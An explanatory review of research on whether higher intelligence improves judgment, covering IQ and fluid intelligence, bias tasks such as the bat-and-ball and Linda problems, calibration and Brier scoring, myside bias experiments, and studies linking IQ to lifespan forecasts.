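# Whether higher intelligence improves judgment, rationality and forecasting accuracy

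## What intelligence, rationality and good judgment mean, and how each is measured

Psychologists have measured intelligence for more than a century, and people who score high on the tests do better, on average, at school and at work. Researchers disagree about whether these people also have better judgment, which here includes weighing evidence (even evidence against one's own opinion), knowing how much one knows, and estimating how likely an event is. Intelligence tests don't measure these skills directly, so researchers have to measure them separately and compare the results with intelligence scores.

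Whether higher intelligence improves judgment matters to anyone who picks people for their judgment, such as an agency hiring analysts. Some people also propose, more speculatively, raising human intelligence by biological means so that humanity judges hard problems better. One such problem is AI alignment, which means making AI systems pursue what their developers or users intend. The proposal assumes that judgment improves with intelligence.

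### General and fluid intelligence

*Genetic variation, brain, and intelligence differences* (Deary, Cox and Hill, 2021) cites a common definition of intelligence as a broad capacity for reasoning, planning, abstract thought and learning from experience. This loose idea became measurable after the psychologist Charles Spearman found in 1904 that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, even when the tests seem to have little in common. John Carroll later reanalyzed more than 400 data sets from the twentieth century and found a common component in every one, which accounted for around 40 percent of the differences between people. Psychologists call it general intelligence, or *g*. The other differences come from narrower abilities, skill at the particular test and measurement error. Nobody knows what causes the overlap between tests, but *g* does not depend much on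 which tests are used, since two varied sets rank people in much the same order.

IQ is the usual measure of *g*. The scale sets the average at 100 and the standard deviation, a measure of spread, at 15 points. About 3 percent of Americans score above 130, according to *Mainstream Science on Intelligence* (Gottfredson, 1997).

Vocabulary and general knowledge draw on crystallized intelligence, which is what a person has already learned. Fluid intelligence is the ability to solve new problems by reasoning. Researchers often measure it with Raven's Progressive Matrices, a set of pattern puzzles without words. *What One Intelligence Test Measures* (Carpenter, Just and Shell, 1990) works through an easy puzzle of this type. The test-taker sees a three-by-three grid with the bottom right cell empty, and eight candidates to fill it. Every row contains one diamond, one triangle and one square. Every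 row also contains one dark set of lines, one striped and one clear. The lines run vertically in the first row, horizontally in the second and obliquely in the third. The third row already has its triangle and diamond, so the missing figure is a square. By the same elimination its lines are dark, and like the other lines in that row they are oblique. Some wrong candidates fit one rule but break the others, so people who stop checking too early can choose a wrong answer.

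Harder puzzles combine more rules or use rules that are harder to spot. Carpenter and colleagues recorded students' eye movements, errors and spoken remarks as they solved the puzzles. They concluded that high scorers differ from the rest mainly in their ability to infer more abstract rules and to keep track of more goals at once.

The grid in a matrix puzzle contains all the information needed, exactly one of the candidate answers is right, and nobody has a stake in which one it is. Real judgments often have none of these features, so a high score on the puzzles is not enough to tell how well someone will judge.

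### Rational thinking and bias

Stanovich and West (2014), in *What intelligence tests miss*, distinguish rational beliefs, which fit the available evidence, from rational actions, which serve the person's goals given what the person believes. A person can be rational in one of these ways but not the other. For example, someone who wants to get well and buys a worthless remedy because he trusts it is acting rationally on a poorly supported belief. A smoker who wants a long life and knows exactly what smoking does has rational beliefs but acts against his own goal.

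Psychologists test rational thinking largely by looking for cognitive biases, which are systematic departures of judgment from a standard of logic, probability or consistent choice. Biased errors lean in the same direction, unlike noise, which scatters evenly around the right answer. Two examples are overconfidence and myside bias, which means evaluating or producing evidence in a way that favors one's own prior opinion.

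A third is neglect of base rates, which Stanovich and West illustrate with a medical test. A virus infects 1 person in 1,000. The test never misses an infection, but it is also positive for 5 percent of healthy people. Out of 1,000 people, the one infected person and about 50 healthy people will test positive, so a randomly chosen person who tests positive has a 1 in 51, or about 2 percent, chance of having the virus. When asked for this probability, people most often answer 95 percent.

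Besides performance on tasks like this, researchers measure habits of mind. The most discussed is actively open-minded thinking, the disposition to look for evidence against one's view and to revise that view. Researchers usually measure it by questionnaire, and Stanovich and Toplak (2023), in *Actively Open-Minded Thinking and Its Measurement*, describe a weakness in their own scale. A person who agrees that beliefs should change in response to evidence may be thinking of which supermarket has the better deli counter, and might answer differently about their vote in the last presidential election.

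### The bat-and-ball problem

The best-known bias task is the first item of the three-question test in Frederick (2005), *Cognitive Reflection and Decision Making*. Together, a bat and a ball cost $1.10. The bat is a dollar more expensive than the ball, and the test-taker has to work out the price of the ball.

The ball costs 5 cents. If it costs *x* dollars, the bat costs *x* + 1.00, so *x* + (*x* + 1.00) = 1.10 and 2*x* = 0.10. The answer that comes to mind at once is 10 cents, but then the bat would cost $1.10 and the pair $1.20.

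The arithmetic is easy, but when Frederick gave the test to 3,428 people, most of them university students, a third got no question right. Even at MIT, the best-scoring location, only 48 percent got all three right. People who answered 10 cents estimated that 92 percent of others would solve the problem. People who answered 5 cents estimated 62 percent, presumably because they had noticed the tempting wrong answer and expected others to give it. People also do much better on a version where a banana and a bagel cost 37 cents and the banana costs 13 cents more than the bagel, numbers that prompt people to calculate.

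Frederick takes a correct answer as a sign of reflection, by which he means the ability or disposition to resist the first response that comes to mind. But the questions also require skill with numbers, so a high score could come from either source. *Cognitive reflection vs. calculation in decision making*, a paper by other researchers, tested this alternative explanation. Some researchers count the test as a measure of rational thinking and others count it as a short intelligence test, so the same result can support opposite conclusions.

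Everyone agrees that the ball costs 5 cents, but the right answer is less clear for another question Frederick asked, which was whether people would take a sure $500 or a 15 percent chance of $1,000,000. Among those who missed every item on a longer, eight-question version of his test, 25 percent took the gamble, compared with 82 percent of those who solved them all. Stanovich and West had argued earlier that if abler people more often give the textbook answer to a reasoning problem, the other answers cannot be equally good. The psychologist Robert Sternberg objected that people with high test scores have "no monopoly on truth". His objection has force here, because if researchers defined good judgment as whatever high scorers choose, they could not test whether high scorers have better judgment.

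A fair comparison therefore needs a standard that does not depend on who gave the answer. One such standard is coherence, which means that judgments are consistent with each other under logic and probability theory. Another is correspondence, which means that judgments match the facts. Campitelli and Labollita (2010) used these terms in *Correlations of cognitive reflection with judgments and choices* and tested correspondence with tasks such as predicting the ratings of chess players.

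### Calibration and the Brier score

Calibration is how closely a person's stated confidence matches how often they are right. If someone is 80 percent confident in each of 100 statements and about 80 are true, they are well calibrated at that level. If only 60 are true, they are overconfident. An example question in *The Effects of Gender and Instructions* is whether the Suez Canal or the Panama Canal is longer; the person picks one and then states the probability that the choice is correct. Measuring calibration takes many answers. A single one reveals almost nothing, since someone who is 80 percent sure should be wrong one time in five.

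Good calibration does not require knowledge. Someone who answers two-option questions by tossing a coin and states 50 percent confidence each time will be right about half the time, and so will be well calibrated. For forecasts, researchers usually want a measure that also reflects how well a forecaster tells likely events from unlikely ones. The most common is the Brier score, which is the squared error of a probability forecast.

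Mellers, Stone and colleagues (2015), in *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis*, used it to score a tournament in which volunteers forecast world events for a research agency of the US intelligence services. The scorer writes 1 for the outcome that occurred and 0 for the one that did not, subtracts the forecast probabilities, squares the differences and adds them up. If a forecaster gives an event a 75 percent chance and it happens, the score is

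(1 − 0.75)² + (0 − 0.25)² = 0.0625 + 0.0625 = 0.125.

If the event does not happen, the same forecast scores (0 − 0.75)² + (1 − 0.25)² = 1.125. Lower is better. The best possible score is 0, the worst is 2, and a forecast of 50 percent always scores 0.5. (Some authors count only one of the two outcomes, which halves every number.)

A forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting the probability she believes, whatever it is. Suppose she thinks an event has a 75 percent chance. If she says so, her expected score is 0.75 × 0.125 + 0.25 × 1.125 = 0.375. If she claims certainty, she can expect to score 0 three times out of four and 2 the fourth time, which averages 0.5. That is worse, because lower scores are better.

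### How to read a correlation

Much of the evidence on intelligence and judgment consists of correlations. A correlation, written *r*, runs from −1 to 1. Its square gives the shared variance, which is the proportion of the variation between people on one measure that goes along with variation on the other. *Towards the Validation of Executive Functioning Assessments*, a clinical study, found a correlation of .727 between Raven's matrices and a vocabulary test, or 53 percent shared variance. Stanovich and West reported correlations of roughly .20 to .35 between intelligence and many tests of probabilistic and scientific reasoning, or about 4 to 12 percent shared variance.

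That sounds like very little, but it may understate the relationship. With a correlation of .30, people with an IQ of 115 (one standard deviation above average) will score an average of 0.3 standard deviations above the mean in judgment. If both traits follow a bell curve, about 60 percent of the people in the upper half for ability will also be in the upper half for judgment, compared with 50 percent if the two were unrelated. An employer selecting hundreds of people would want that edge, but it is a poor basis for trusting any one person's judgment.

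Mellers and colleagues found a correlation of −.23 between Raven's scores and Brier scores. Lower Brier scores are better, so the negative correlation means that forecasters with higher Raven's scores tended to be more accurate.

Restriction of range is one of two things that can make a correlation look smaller than it is. It occurs when everyone in a sample is similar on one of the measures. If everyone in a study is bright, differences in intelligence cannot explain much about who judges well, even if they explain a good deal in the general population. The forecasters in the tournament all had at least a bachelor's degree, and they averaged 8.56 out of 12 on a short form of Raven's matrices, against 7.07 for first-year students at the University of Toronto. An entry requirement tends to cut off the lower end of the range, although a high average does not prove that the spread is narrow.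 Frederick said that because many of his own respondents came from selective universities, the differences he found were likely smaller than those in a more representative sample.

An unreliable test also reduces the observed correlation. Reliability runs from 0 to 1 and measures how consistently a test ranks people. Random error in either measure brings the correlation closer to zero. Mellers and colleagues gave their forecasters three numeracy questions with a reliability of only .11, because nearly everyone got them right. Reliability was .55 for Frederick's three questions and .88 for the Brier scores. On the standard assumptions, the observed correlation is the true one multiplied by the square root of the product of the two reliabilities, so a true correlation of .30 between Frederick's test and accuracy would appear as about .21.

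Correcting for measurement error can raise a correlation substantially. In *Italian adaptation and validation of the International Cognitive Ability Resource 16*, Tolomeo, Ceraudo and colleagues (2026) gave 486 Italian adults a free 16-item intelligence test and a six-question version of Frederick's test. The raw scores correlated at .62, which rose to .81 once the researchers modeled the measurement error. Despite this strong correlation, they decline to treat Frederick's test as a pure measure of *g*, because the overlap was closest with the verbal reasoning items and a model that placed both tests under a single general factor did not work. Stanovich and West maintain that the correlations they report leave room for large gaps between intelligence and rationality, even after corrections for reliability and range.

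A correlation between intelligence and judgment, however it is corrected, doesn't show what would happen to a person's judgment if their intelligence increased. More intelligent people tend to stay in education longer, for instance, and some of their advantage in judgment could come from what they learned there.

### Four views

There are four competing views of how intelligence relates to good judgment, though a person could hold parts of more than one. Stanovich and West treat rational thinking as a skill separate from intelligence. They would expect higher intelligence to help modestly on some tasks and make little difference on others, especially those involving myside bias. Other researchers regard intelligence as the main source of good judgment and expect judgment to improve on all kinds of tasks as intelligence rises. A third, more pessimistic view is that intelligence mostly helps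 people defend what they already believe. If so, more intelligent people would argue better without being right more often, and opponents on a contested question could end up further apart. The fourth view is that good judgment comes from practice and feedback, so higher intelligence would help beginners most and do little in fields where people rarely find out whether they were right.

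## The view that rational thinking is a skill separate from intelligence

Keith Stanovich of the University of Toronto, Richard West of James Madison University and Maggie Toplak of York University in Canada accept that intelligence tests measure something important. But they argue that the tests show how well people reason when they know they have to, and very little about whether they will do so unprompted. Stanovich (2020) points out in *Overcoming Miserly Processing* that anyone who takes an IQ test can tell that a quick guess won't do. Bias tasks lack that cue and have a wrong answer that feels right.

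### How the model works

One of Stanovich's examples is a problem that the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman published in 1983. Linda is 31, single, outspoken and very bright. As a philosophy student she cared about discrimination and social justice and joined anti-nuclear demonstrations. People must judge whether she is more likely to be a bank teller or a bank teller who is also a feminist. Many choose the feminist bank teller, but that can't be more likely, because every feminist bank teller is also a bank teller.

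According to the model, the wrong answer comes to mind automatically because it fits the description. To avoid the error, a person has to notice that this answer needs checking, hold it back while working out an alternative, and know that two things together are never more probable than either one alone.

Noticing the need to check depends largely on disposition, meaning how inclined someone is to question a first response. The rule is learned knowledge. Intelligence matters most for holding back the first answer and working out another, because the person has to keep an imagined situation in mind without confusing it with what they believe about the real one. The three researchers call this separation decoupling. In the Beautiful Minds interview *Rationality, Bias, Politics, and AI*, Stanovich conjectured that tests of fluid intelligence mainly measure the capacity to sustain it.

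People can therefore get the Linda problem wrong for different reasons. Someone who never learned the rule has no grounds for rejecting the first answer that comes to mind. Someone else may know the rule but not think to apply it, and Stanovich believes that the typical wrong answer involves no inner struggle. The paleontologist Stephen Jay Gould did struggle, because he knew the right answer but, he wrote, "a little homunculus in my head continues to jump up and down", shouting that Linda couldn't be a bank teller.

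With enough practice, applying a rule also becomes automatic, and people no longer have a wrong first response to suppress. A statistician might answer the Linda problem correctly at once. Stanovich and Toplak (2023), in *A good architecture for fast and slow thinking*, concede that older theories of this type exaggerated how often people have to override a first response. Stanovich also says in the interview that the vast majority of automatic responses are sound.

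One weakness of the model is that its parts are hard to measure separately. Stanovich himself says that noticing a conflict and having learned the rule well may be a single process, since people who know the rule better spot conflicts more easily. If so, what looks like a careless disposition could be incomplete knowledge of the rule, a problem that people who learn quickly will tend to have less often. A model with three adjustable parts can also explain almost any result after the fact, so testing it requires a prediction that could fail.

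### When ability should help

The model predicts that ability will help a good deal when a task tells people to set their beliefs aside, and much less when it does not, because spare mental capacity helps people suppress a response only if they see a reason to suppress it. Suppose, using hypothetical numbers, that among people who see a reason, 90 percent of the more able and 50 percent of the less able succeed. If the instructions alert everyone, the two groups will differ by 40 percentage points. If nothing alerts them and only one person in ten in each group notices unaided, 9 percent of the more able and 5 percent of the less able will avoid the error, a difference of 4 points.

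Stanovich, West and Toplak (2013), in *Myside Bias, Rational Thinking, and Intelligence*, compare tasks of both kinds. In the syllogism task, people decide whether a conclusion follows from two premises. One example is: all things that are smoked are good for the health; cigarettes are smoked; therefore cigarettes are good for the health. The conclusion is false, but it follows from the premises. The instructions stress that people should suppose the premises are true even if they seem false. People with higher ability are better at setting aside what they know about cigarettes when they answer.

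In the argument-rating task, participants read what several students said while reasoning aloud about abortion, and grade the quality of the reasoning. Nobody tells them to ignore their own opinion of abortion.

In the argument-writing task, participants learn that a year of university costs $12,000, of which students pay about $3,500 and taxpayers pay the rest. They then write arguments for and against making students pay the full cost. Asking for both sides gives participants some hint that balance matters, but the researchers don't tell them that a lopsided list will count as bias.

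### The experiments on myside bias

In the 1980s the cognitive scientist David Perkins found the earliest sign that ability matters little in tasks like these when he asked people for arguments on an issue. More intelligent people produced more arguments in total, but intelligence was much less related to the number they produced against their own position. In 2003 Toplak and Stanovich found a similar result with tuition fees, the sale of organs and other controversies. Participants wrote more arguments for their own side than against it, and the size of the imbalance did not correlate with cognitive ability.

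In 2005 Stanovich and three colleagues asked people to explain, for example, why some criminals reoffend, and then to give evidence for and against their own theories. People of high and low intelligence offered a very similar mix of good and poor evidence. When Stanovich and West used the abortion task, participants gave higher grades to arguments on their own side, although experts had judged the two sides' arguments about equal in quality. This preference was as common among people with high scores as among people with low ones.

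Stanovich and West also looked for bias in people's existing beliefs. Smokers were less likely than others to acknowledge the harm from secondhand smoke, and heavier drinkers were less likely to acknowledge the health risks of alcohol. People who had voted for George W. Bush were more likely than John Kerry's voters to think that the invasion of Iraq had made Americans safer from terrorists. Either side could be wrong, since nonsmokers could be exaggerating the danger of smoke just as smokers could be playing it down. But if cognitive ability made people more objective, these gaps should be narrower among people with higher ability.

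Stanovich and West reported in 2007 that two experiments with 1,484 university students gave "very little evidence" that ability reduced myside bias. According to the 2013 review, the students showed this bias on 15 policy beliefs, and it was not smaller in the more able group on any of them. This presumably means not reliably smaller, because if ability made no difference, chance alone should have made the bias slightly smaller among the more able on about half of the beliefs.

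In the best-known experiment, one group of participants read that, according to the US Department of Transportation, a particular German car was eight times more likely than a typical family car to kill the occupants of another car in a crash. They then said whether the United States should ban its sale. A separate group read the same statistic about the Ford Explorer, the American car it actually described, and said whether Germany should ban it.

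| Participants who thought that | German car in the United States | Ford Explorer in Germany |
|---|---|---|
| the country should ban its sale | 78.4% | 51.4% |
| the car should not be allowed on the streets like other cars | 73.7% | 39.2% |

The participants were much harsher on the foreign car, and those above the median in intelligence were as biased as those below it. Each person saw only one version, so nobody had an obvious reason to ask whether the car's nationality was affecting their answer. Stanovich and colleagues consider this a strength of the design, because people outside the laboratory rarely see both versions of a question either.

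Some of the 27-point gap on the ban may not come from favoring one's own country. The scenarios name the Ford Explorer but describe the other vehicle only as "a particular German car". Participants may have known people who drove Explorers safely, or felt that Germany's laws were not their concern. These possibilities cast more doubt on the size of the bias than on the finding that it is unrelated to ability. Still, if a large part of the gap isn't bias, we have less reason to expect intelligence to shrink it.

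### Could narrow samples and noisy scores explain the result?

Most participants in these studies were university students, so restriction of range will have weakened any correlation with ability. The authors acknowledge this, but reply that several of the correlations were zero, not just low, and that one would expect some relationship even among students.

The other worry is noise, since many bias scores are differences between two scores. In the argument-writing task, for instance, the bias score is the number of arguments for one's own side minus the number against it. *The Measurement of Individual Differences in Cognitive Biases* (Berthet, 2021) also used a difference score to measure outcome bias, the tendency to judge a decision by how it turned out. Participants rated poor decisions that ended well, such as going to a party two days before an important exam and passing anyway, and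 sensible decisions that ended badly. Each person's score was the difference between their average ratings for the two types of decision.

A difference score can be much less reliable than the two scores that go into it. If the two scores have equal spread and independent errors, the standard formula is

reliability of the difference = (average reliability of the two scores − their correlation) / (1 − their correlation).

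Take two measures that each have a reliability of 0.8 and that correlate at 0.6. The difference between them has a reliability of

(0.8 − 0.6) / (1 − 0.6) = 0.5.

A difference score is less reliable than the two measures behind it because subtraction removes what they have in common but keeps the errors of both. If each measure has a variance of 1, of which 0.2 is random error, and the two correlate at 0.6, the variance of the difference is 1 + 1 − 2 × 0.6 = 0.8. The error variance is 0.2 + 0.2 = 0.4, so half of the variation in the difference score is random error and its reliability is 0.5. If the two measures correlate at 0.7, the reliability falls to 0.33.

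The narrow range of ability among students and the unreliability of bias scores could conceal a modest benefit of intelligence, but probably not a large one. Suppose the true correlation between ability and avoiding myside bias is .30 in the general population. If the spread of ability among students is 70 percent of the spread in the population, the correlation falls to about .21. A bias score with a reliability of 0.5 reduces it further, to about .15, and a study of 100 students would miss a correlation that small about two times in three. Under the same conditions, a true correlation of .50 would fall to about .26, which a study of several hundred students should easily detect.

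The car experiment avoids difference scores, since each participant saw one version and has no individual bias score, but it has a related problem. Testing whether ability reduces the bias requires comparing the gap between versions among more able people with the gap among less able people. With equal groups, the margin of error on that comparison is twice that on the bias itself, so a study needs four times as many people to detect an effect of the same size. An experiment can therefore provide conclusive evidence of a bias but little evidence about whether it is, for example, a quarter smaller in the more able half.

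Ability can also have zero correlation with bias when bias is measured precisely. In several studies by the psychologist Klaczynski and colleagues, participants criticized flawed experiments whose conclusions either agreed or disagreed with their opinions. Participants with higher verbal ability reasoned better about both kinds of experiment, and so probably caught more of the flaws, but they were as biased as the rest because they were still harder on the experiments they disagreed with. If ability improves both scores equally, it will not correlate with the difference between them, which is the measure of bias.

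### What makes the syllogism task different

The best reply to the worry about student samples is that ability does predict some biases among students. Stanovich and West (2008), in *On the Relative Independence of Thinking Biases and Cognitive Ability*, ran seven studies in which ability did not correlate with a long list of biases, including framing effects (choosing differently when the same options are worded differently), anchoring, base-rate neglect and the error in the Linda problem. In a further experiment, ability did correlate with avoiding several other biases, including belief bias, the error in the syllogism task of letting the truth of a conclusion affect one's judgment of whether it follows. Restriction of range should have weakened these correlations too, so it can't fully explain why the seven studies found none.

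This fits the prediction about instructions, but the syllogism task differs from the argument tasks in other ways, including how it is scored. Berthet notes that researchers usually score belief bias by counting right answers. They don't have to subtract one noisy score from another, so a correlation with ability is easier to detect.

Another is the kind of belief involved, which Stanovich and Toplak now emphasize. They say that belief bias involves testable beliefs, such as whether roses are red. Someone told that roses on another planet are always brown would readily accept it. Myside bias involves convictions, which people hold with emotion and often for moral reasons, and which facts alone cannot settle. For example, it is a testable belief that health care is the second-largest item in the US federal budget, but the claim that Americans spend too much on health care can easily become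 a conviction. On this account, a conviction may be too hard to set aside, however able the person is and whatever the instructions say.

Telling people to put their opinion of abortion aside should let the more able outperform others if the instruction is what matters, but it may not help much if conviction is. To find out which explanation is right, researchers would have to give the same argument-rating task with and without the instruction and score both versions the same way.

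Framing effects offer some indirect evidence, because they need not involve convictions. In the 2008 studies, which showed different wordings to different people, ability did not predict framing effects. But Stanovich reports in the Beautiful Minds interview that on the Comprehensive Assessment of Rational Thinking, a test battery he later built with West and Toplak, avoiding framing effects correlates with ability at about .25 to .35. To give each person a framing score, a test has to show that person both wordings, and seeing both is a hint that the answers should match. A stronger correlation when people get this hint fits the prediction about instructions. However, showing everyone both wordings also makes differences between people easier to detect, so the evidence doesn't rule out a purely statistical explanation.

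### Is it a skill?

If rational thinking is a skill, people who are good at one part of it would probably be good at others. The evidence for this is weak. In *Measuring Individual Differences in Decision Biases*, Aczel, Bago and colleagues (2015) gave 1,279 people, mostly Hungarian university students, one of two questionnaires with 13 bias tasks each. Berthet puts the reliability of the total scores at 0.37 for one questionnaire and 0.23 for the other. Scores this unreliable could not correlate strongly with intelligence even if rational thinking and intelligence were closely related.

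Stanovich answers in the interview that rationality is not a single trait. He compares it to life stress, which researchers measure by adding up events such as divorce, illness and the loss of a job. Divorce and illness both count as stress whether or not divorce makes illness more likely. He says one of his greatest regrets is a composite rationality score that his group once published.

This is a reasonable answer to the low totals, but an incomplete one. In a second study with 527 people, Aczel and colleagues used three versions of the task for each of seven biases and concluded that even tasks meant to measure the same bias may not be interchangeable. Scales with many questions for each bias can be more reliable. Berthet describes a set of them on which six out of seven biases reached a reliability above 0.70. His review also concludes that performance on bias tasks correlates only moderately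 with cognitive ability, which supports the view that something besides intelligence is involved. But he lists confirmation bias, which includes myside bias, among those that still lacked a reliable measure, although his own experiments suggest that one is possible.

Myside bias is the strongest case for a gap between intelligence and rationality, but it also looks the least like a skill of any bias. Stanovich and Toplak report that people who show a lot of it on one topic do not tend to show a lot on another. Noisy scores could explain some of this, since two bias scores that are each half noise can't correlate above .50. But some beliefs consistently provoke more myside bias than others, and that finding comes from averages over many people, in which individual noise mostly cancels out. Stanovich and Toplak suggest that the amount of bias may vary more between beliefs than between people.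 They also doubt that myside bias is always irrational.

The model faces a further difficulty. If noticing the need to question oneself is a disposition, people who score high on actively open-minded thinking should show less myside bias. Stanovich and Toplak found that these scores don't predict myside bias, although they predict performance on many other bias tasks, often even after controlling for cognitive ability. They call this result disconcerting because avoiding myside bias is close to the definition of open-minded thinking. They suggest that a question like the one about the German car may not prompt even an open-minded person to question their own view, or that people notice the need to do so but their convictions override it.

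Stanovich now says that most cognitive biases correlate moderately with intelligence, a narrower position than the 2008 list of uncorrelated biases suggested. The Beautiful Minds interview gives correlations of .45 to .55 for probabilistic and scientific reasoning, well above the .20 to .35 that he and West reported in 2014. He still maintains that myside bias is unrelated to intelligence. The case for a separate skill is therefore weakest for reasoning about probability, where researchers can measure stable differences between people. It is strongest for judgments about one's own convictions, but it is doubtful that people differ stably in how they make these.

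## The view that intelligence is the main source of good judgment

On this view, people judge well mostly because they are intelligent, and tests of rational thinking largely measure intelligence. Stanovich's model is compatible with this view, since people who learn quickly will know more rules and recognize more situations where those rules apply.

Intelligence could also improve the first answer that comes to mind, which would leave fewer errors to catch. *Understanding the relationship between rationality and intelligence* (Burgoyne, Mashburn and colleagues, 2021) describes a 2018 study by Thompson and colleagues in which people with higher intelligence scores were more likely to get reasoning problems right intuitively.

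### A test of what IQ tests miss

Stanovich, West and Toplak built the Comprehensive Assessment of Rational Thinking to measure the thinking skills they believe intelligence tests leave out. Its subtests, of which there are about 20, cover biases such as framing and anchoring, as well as calibration, probability, personal finance, superstition and belief in conspiracy theories.

According to Burgoyne and colleagues, the three researchers' 2016 book on the test reported a correlation of .695 between the total score and an intelligence test, which means the two share 48 percent of their variance. The correlation should be weak if these skills were largely separate from intelligence. Yagudin, Grilo and Leech (2023) point out in *Good judgment* that IQ is about as closely related to reading comprehension.

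The figure seems hard to square with the correlations of .25 to .35 that Stanovich gives for framing effects on the same test. However, a total can correlate much more strongly with intelligence than its parts do. Suppose that each of 20 subtests correlates at .35 with intelligence and at .20 with every other subtest. If they all count equally, the total correlates with intelligence at

(20 × .35) / √(20 + 20 × 19 × .20) = 7 / √96 ≈ .71.

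When subtest scores are added together, the errors and peculiarities of each subtest partly cancel out, while the advantage from intelligence accumulates. A researcher who studies one bias at a time can therefore find that intelligence matters little, even if it matters a lot for judgment across many tasks.

The intelligence test in this comparison was short and entirely verbal, with antonyms, analogies and a word checklist. Skill with words may explain some of the correlation, although a fuller intelligence test might also have produced a stronger one. Yagudin and colleagues do not list myside bias among the subtests, so the correlation is little evidence about the bias that Stanovich considers least related to intelligence.

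Yagudin and colleagues also doubt the test's practical value, because nobody has shown that it predicts important outcomes better than IQ alone. There is better evidence for an older set of decision tasks. In 2007 Bruine de Bruin, Parker and Fischhoff found that although total scores on these tasks correlated at .61 with Raven's matrices, low scorers had more bad outcomes in life even after controlling for fluid intelligence.

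### Rationality as a latent variable

A latent variable is a quantity that researchers estimate from what several tests have in common, because they can't observe it directly. Random errors on different tests are unrelated, so they don't contribute to what the tests share. The correlation between two latent variables therefore estimates how strongly the two would correlate if researchers could measure both without error.

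Burgoyne and colleagues used this method with 331 people aged 18 to 35 from the Georgia Institute of Technology and the surrounding city of Atlanta. About half had never been to college, so restriction of range was less of a problem than in most of Stanovich's studies. Participants took ten tests of cognitive ability, including Raven's matrices. The latent variable for rationality came from three tasks:

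- **Conjunction problems.** These resemble the Linda problem.
- **Stereotype problems.** In one example, a sample contains 996 women and 4 men. Participants read a description of a randomly chosen member, which may fit a stereotype of men, and say which sex the person is more likely to be.
- **Card problems.** Four cards show A, D, 4 and 7, and the rule is that a card with an A on one side has an even number on the other. Participants choose two cards to turn over to test the rule. The right choices are A and 7, because only an A paired with an odd number would break the rule, but many people choose the 4.

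To estimate the latent variable, the researchers give each task a number, called its loading, chosen so that multiplying two tasks' loadings gives the correlation between them. The loadings were .86 for the conjunction problems, .57 for the stereotype problems and .33 for the card problems. For example, multiplying .86 by .57 gives .49, the observed correlation between the conjunction and stereotype problems. A squared loading is the share of a task's variance that the latent variable accounts for, which was 74 percent for the conjunction problems and 11 percent for the card problems. So "rationality" in this study mostly means doing well on conjunction problems like the one about Linda.

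Rationality in this sense correlated with general intelligence at .54, or 29 percent shared variance. A model that treated the two as identical fit the data significantly worse. The three tasks also still shared some variance after the researchers controlled for general intelligence. Burgoyne and colleagues therefore agree with Stanovich that rationality tests measure something other ability tests miss, though they add that some of it could come from the questions' similar format.

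Three tasks are a narrow basis for a conclusion about rationality, and each has flaws. The card problems were so hard that participants solved fewer than one in ten on average, which leaves little room for differences between people. On some of the stereotype problems, the official answer is debatable. One describes a man named Kurt, who works on Wall Street and wears Armani suits, and the base rate is about 332 farmhouse residents for every condo resident. If a condo resident is 300 times as likely as a farmhouse resident to fit Kurt's description, the two answers are almost equally probable.

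The researchers also gave participants a fourth task, on base rates in medical tests and similar cases, but people who did better on everything else did worse on it. They left it out of the latent variable and suspect that the wording confused people, since some questions did not state the test's false positive rate. That reason is plausible, but leaving out a task with conflicting results makes rationality look more like a single ability than it did in the full data.

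### Attention control

Burgoyne and colleagues also asked why intelligence and rationality go together. They focused on attention control, the ability to stay focused on a goal despite distraction. In one of their tests, an asterisk flashes on one side of a screen and a letter appears briefly on the other. People have to resist looking at the flash or they miss the letter. Resisting the tempting answer in the Linda problem could require the same ability.

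Attention control correlated with rationality at .49. It fully accounted for the relationship between rationality and working memory (the ability to hold information in mind while using it). It also partly accounted for the relationship between rationality and fluid intelligence, which fell from .56 to .32 once attention control was taken into account. If attention control explains why some people resist a tempting answer, some of what Stanovich attributes to disposition may be ability.

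However, attention control was very hard to distinguish from fluid intelligence. The two correlated at .93, and at about .83 to .85 after the researchers removed one of the attention tests. Showing that one accounts for part of what the other predicts is therefore weak evidence about mechanisms. The researchers also measured existing abilities without trying to change them, so they can't say whether training attention would improve judgment.

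### Biases that hardly go together

The choice of tasks matters a great deal. Stankov's *Overemphasized “g”* (2017) summarizes his research with two colleagues on seven biases, including anchoring, hindsight bias, outcome bias and the sunk cost effect, the tendency to continue with something because of what one has already spent on it. The biases correlated with each other at only .06 on average. When the researchers grouped them into two broader factors, the factors correlated with fluid and crystallized intelligence at an average of .17.

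Stankov considers the reliability of these measures satisfactory, so unreliable measurement is not a sufficient explanation. *The heuristics-and-biases inventory* (Berthet and de Gardelle, 2023) reviews 108 studies. Only 14 of the 78 studies with several questions per task reported reliability, which was usually above .70, with framing and sunk cost as the main exceptions. The case for intelligence as the main source of good judgment is thus much stronger for reasoning about probability than for biases in general.

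### Judging one's own chance of survival

People's beliefs about how long they will live have consequences for them, unlike their answers on tests like these. The economist Chris Dawson of the University of Bath studied such beliefs in *IQ, Genes, and Miscalibrated Expectations* (2025), using data on 3,946 people from a nationally representative survey of the English population over 50. Between 2002 and 2019, interviewers repeatedly asked them how likely they were to live to a certain age, such as 75 or 85. Dawson compared their answers with official life tables, which give average chances of survival. Someone who says 40 percent when the table gives 65 percent has an error of 25 percentage points.

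ScienceBlog's *Higher IQ Predicts Better Life Decisions* gives predicted errors of 26.37 points for people with an IQ of 70 and 12.13 points for people with an IQ of 130. Those figures imply that error falls by about 18 percent with each additional standard deviation of IQ, which matches Dawson's genetic estimate. The link with people's actual test scores was weaker, at roughly 10 percent per standard deviation. At that rate, the error at an IQ of 70 would be about one and a half times the error at 130, whereas the article's figures make it more than twice as large.

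Dawson told the journalist Eric Dolan that he had expected people with lower IQs to be too optimistic, but they were more wrong in both directions. Dolan (2025) explains in *People with higher intelligence make more accurate predictions about their lifespan* that their answers also varied more, so a person with a low IQ might give very different chances of reaching 80 in different interviews. People who fall ill should lower their estimate, but large swings without a reason would make it hard to plan for retirement.

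Life tables are a questionable standard of accuracy, however, because more intelligent people live longer. *Childhood IQ and survival to 79* followed Scottish people who had taken an intelligence test at age 11. About 45 percent of the lowest-scoring fifth survived to 79, compared with 65 percent of the highest-scoring fifth. Just under 70 percent of the lowest fifth and 80 percent of the highest fifth survived to 70, so among those who reached 70, about 65 percent and 81 percent lived to 79.

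Suppose a life table gives all 70-year-olds a 73 percent chance of reaching 79, but the true chance is 65 percent for people in the lowest fifth and 81 percent for people in the highest. If everyone underestimates their own chance by 6 points, the lowest fifth will say 59 percent and appear to be wrong by 14 points. The highest fifth will say 75 percent and appear to be wrong by only 2, although their judgment is no better. This matters for Dawson's study because his respondents' answers averaged about 6 points below the life tables.

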